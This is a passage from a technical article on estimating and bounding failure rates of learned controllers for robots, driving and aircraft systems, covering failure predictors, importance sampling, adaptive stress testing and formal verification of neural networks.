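| Parking | 132 | at least 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 836 | at least 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 663 | at least 227 | 291 |

When starting conditions were rerun, the humanoid failed in about 41% of those it had failed before and about 4% of those it had passed, according to the failure rates that Xu and colleagues report. Failure was therefore about ten times as likely after an early failure as after an early pass, which supports the assumption. But more than half of the final version's failures came from starting conditions that an earlier version had passed. Each condition had only one new run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

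DreamTest is a more elaborate predictor. It uses every step of the training runs to train a world model, a network that predicts what the controller will observe and do next. Given a new starting condition, it simulates several possible runs in this model and scores the risk of failure. The real simulator then runs only the 50 conditions the search selects.

With its best search method for each task, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 in the humanoid task and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one in parking and DonkeyCar and at most four in the humanoid task.

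The DonkeyCar result for random testing is odd, because the final controller failed in 12.8% of the rerun conditions, and 50 random tests at that rate should produce about six failures. The random roads may have been easier than those in the training records. All three controllers failed much more often than the humanoid controllers from 2018, so these results don't show how well DreamTest finds very rare failures.

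Another option is to correct the predictor as test results come in. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) presents such a method, but its performance still depends on how good the initial predictor is.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests. The chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

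$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller passes 1,000 random tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show this.

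The typical humanoid controller would still have about a 6.5% chance of completing 300,000 random runs without a fall. A tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than in the controller's entire training.

Uesato and colleagues also give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer accidents than that, the company would need

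$$\frac{3}{1/100{,}000{,}000} = 300 \text{ million miles}$$

without an accident. After only 100 million clean miles, a car with exactly this accident rate would still have had a 37% chance of a perfect record. If one accident occurred during the tests, the required distance would rise to about 474 million miles. The count should also restart when developers change the controller, because the earlier miles tested a different one.

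The bound applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. If all 300 million miles were driven in dry weather, they would give no bound on the accident rate in snow. Similarly, a robot arm could pass 1,000 tests with its camera in the usual place and still fail every test with the camera moved. An overfitted controller can therefore have a very low upper bound on its failure rate if the tests resemble its training.

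### From guided failures to a failure rate

The predictor found a fall about once in 33 runs of the typical humanoid controller, but this 3% is more than 3,000 times the true failure rate. The crash ratios from MDPFuzz and its replication can't be read as failure rates either. Repeated tests can further inflate the share of tests that fail. In one DonkeyCar experiment by Xu and colleagues, an average of 36.8 of 50 guided tests failed, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the training records. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) also warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that speeding up the search for failures can make the resulting probabilities misleading.

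Importance sampling corrects the estimate by giving each failure a weight. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the tests. With $c_i = 1$ if test $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In an invented example, 1% of a car's trips are on ice, 0.5% are into low sun, and the rest are ordinary. The controller crashes on 10% of icy trips and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 0.1%. A tester runs 1,000 tests, half of them on ice, and gets 50 crashes. The raw share is 5%, but each icy test has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is

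$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

With 1,000 random tests, the tester would expect only one crash and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose the controller also crashes on 40% of trips into low sun, which raises the true crash rate to 0.3%. If the search never tests low sun, the estimate stays at 0.1%, and more tests only make that wrong number look more precise. Weighting can't correct the estimate, because the search found no low-sun crashes to weight.

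Testing a dangerous condition too rarely also makes the estimate unreliable. If 0.1% of the tests are in low sun, each low-sun crash has a weight of $0.005/0.001 = 5$. In 1,000 tests there is a 67% chance of no low-sun crashes, which leaves the estimate at about 0.1%. A single low-sun crash raises it to about 0.6%. Over many repetitions the estimates would average the correct 0.3%, but most of them would be too low.

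Searches have missed regions like this in practice. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its tests towards the worst runs so far. In one driving scenario with an extremely low collision probability, the method generated no failures. In another, it performed poorly in two regions that contained many of the true failures.

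Testers often mix some ordinary random tests into the guided ones as a safeguard. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the tests come from normal conditions, no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. In the example, making 10% of the tests random would ensure that at least 0.05% of all tests, or about one in 2,000, are in low sun. Because that share is so small, the tester would still need tens of thousands of tests to measure those crashes well.

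Computing the weights also requires knowing how often each condition occurs in normal use. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that testers of realistic autonomous systems rarely have a model of these frequencies. If low sun is twice as common as the tester assumes, the estimate will give crashes in low sun half their proper weight.

### Failure-rate estimates for learned controllers

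Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor for importance sampling. They drew random starting conditions and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, so a condition with four times the risk was twice as likely to be kept. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000.

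These are reductions of about 14 and 34 times, much smaller than those for finding one failure. A search can stop at the first failure, but a good estimate of the failure rate needs tests from every region that contributes substantially to it. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of random runs, which should have revealed any serious gap in coverage. Most testers can't do that many runs. The paper suggests running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone.

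Better estimates also help developers choose between controllers. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling to test a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on uneven ground. From 119,990 guided runs, they estimated a weighted failure rate of 0.0358%. At that rate, the same number of random runs would produce about 43 failures. The guided runs produced at least 681 (0.57%), about 16 times as many.

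They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. The trials had very unequal weights, which reduced the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = 12.44$$

With equal weights, this number would be 50, so a few trials with large weights strongly influenced the result. He and colleagues also point out that their candidate starting conditions may not match everything the robot would meet in use.

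When conditions vary during a run, the run's weight is the product of one factor per time step. If a tester doubles the probability of a strong gust at each of ten steps, a run in which all ten gusts occur has a weight of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Over long runs, the weights can become so unequal that the estimate is useless.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) find rare failures by training a network to choose disturbances based on the system's current state. In one test, a hand-written controller balanced a pendulum, and the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. This produced falls on both sides, while 200 random runs produced none. On four simulated systems, the method estimated failure probability more accurately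 than random testing and earlier importance-sampling methods did.

### Adaptive stress testing

The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals of safety testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues chose this goal in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) because a search can almost always force a failure with unlikely disturbances, such as another car swerving across at the last moment.

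The method trains a second learning system to choose disturbances at each time step, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. This system earns rewards for causing a failure through likely disturbances. Among the runs that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. For example, a crash that requires one gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more likely than a crash that requires three independent gusts with probabilities of 1 in 20, because the three together have a probability of only 1 in 8,000.

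Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They also developed a differential version, which looks for situations where the new system fails but an older one succeeds. A tester could look for overfitting in the same way, by searching for likely disturbances under which the tested controller fails but a reference controller trained on more varied conditions succeeds.

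The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of one in a million, and 5,000 other crashes each have a probability of one in 10 million. The total probability of a crash is about one in 2,000. Delecki and colleagues note that searches for individual failures tend to converge on one and leave the others unexplored.

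Researchers still use the method, for example on ship systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a simpler approach for very reliable controllers, which prioritizes the tasks that the tester expects to be hardest. The paper warns that testing only the hardest tasks may not be enough. The LIBERO-RIG results support this concern, since one robot controller did better with a large camera movement than with a smaller one.

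### What formal verification can guarantee

When a test has only a few variables, a tester can try every combination on a grid. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) ran a full grid of 1,152 trials with a learned driving controller to check a faster method for finding the boundary between success and failure. A full grid can still miss a failure that lies between its points.

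Formal verification can cover cases that random testing misses. It uses a mathematical model of the system to prove that a property holds in every case the model includes. Lee and colleagues point out that formal verification can prove the absence of failures, which sampling cannot do.

The made-up steering network with four neurons shows how such a proof can work. The network steers to the right by $20(h_1 - h_2)$ degrees, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two neurons. Suppose that, for every image in some range, a calculation proves that $h_1$ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and $h_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The steering angle must then be between

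$$20(0.6 - 0.3) = 6° \qquad\text{and}\qquad 20(0.8 - 0.1) = 14°$$

The network therefore steers right for every image in the range. Passing 1,000 tests on random images from that range would not rule out its steering the wrong way on up to 0.3% of the images in it.

The calculation can also be inconclusive. If $h_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.8 and $h_2$ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the angle is somewhere between 4° left and 10° right. Either the network steers left on some images, or the extreme values that would make it do so never occur together. Finding out which requires a more exact calculation.

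The computation needed for exact calculations grows rapidly with the size of the network. A common type of neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. A proof may have to consider both cases for each neuron, which gives about a million combinations for 20 neurons and more than $10^{90}$ for 301. Verification software can rule out many combinations early, but the growth is still rapid. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, notes that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification, so testers rely on simulation.

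Even for a small network, a proof about the steering angle doesn't prove that the car will stay on the road. Proving that would also require a model of how the car moves and how its position affects the camera image. The proof also holds only for the inputs it covers. If it covers only small changes in brightness around the training images, an overfitted network could still fail when the camera moves.
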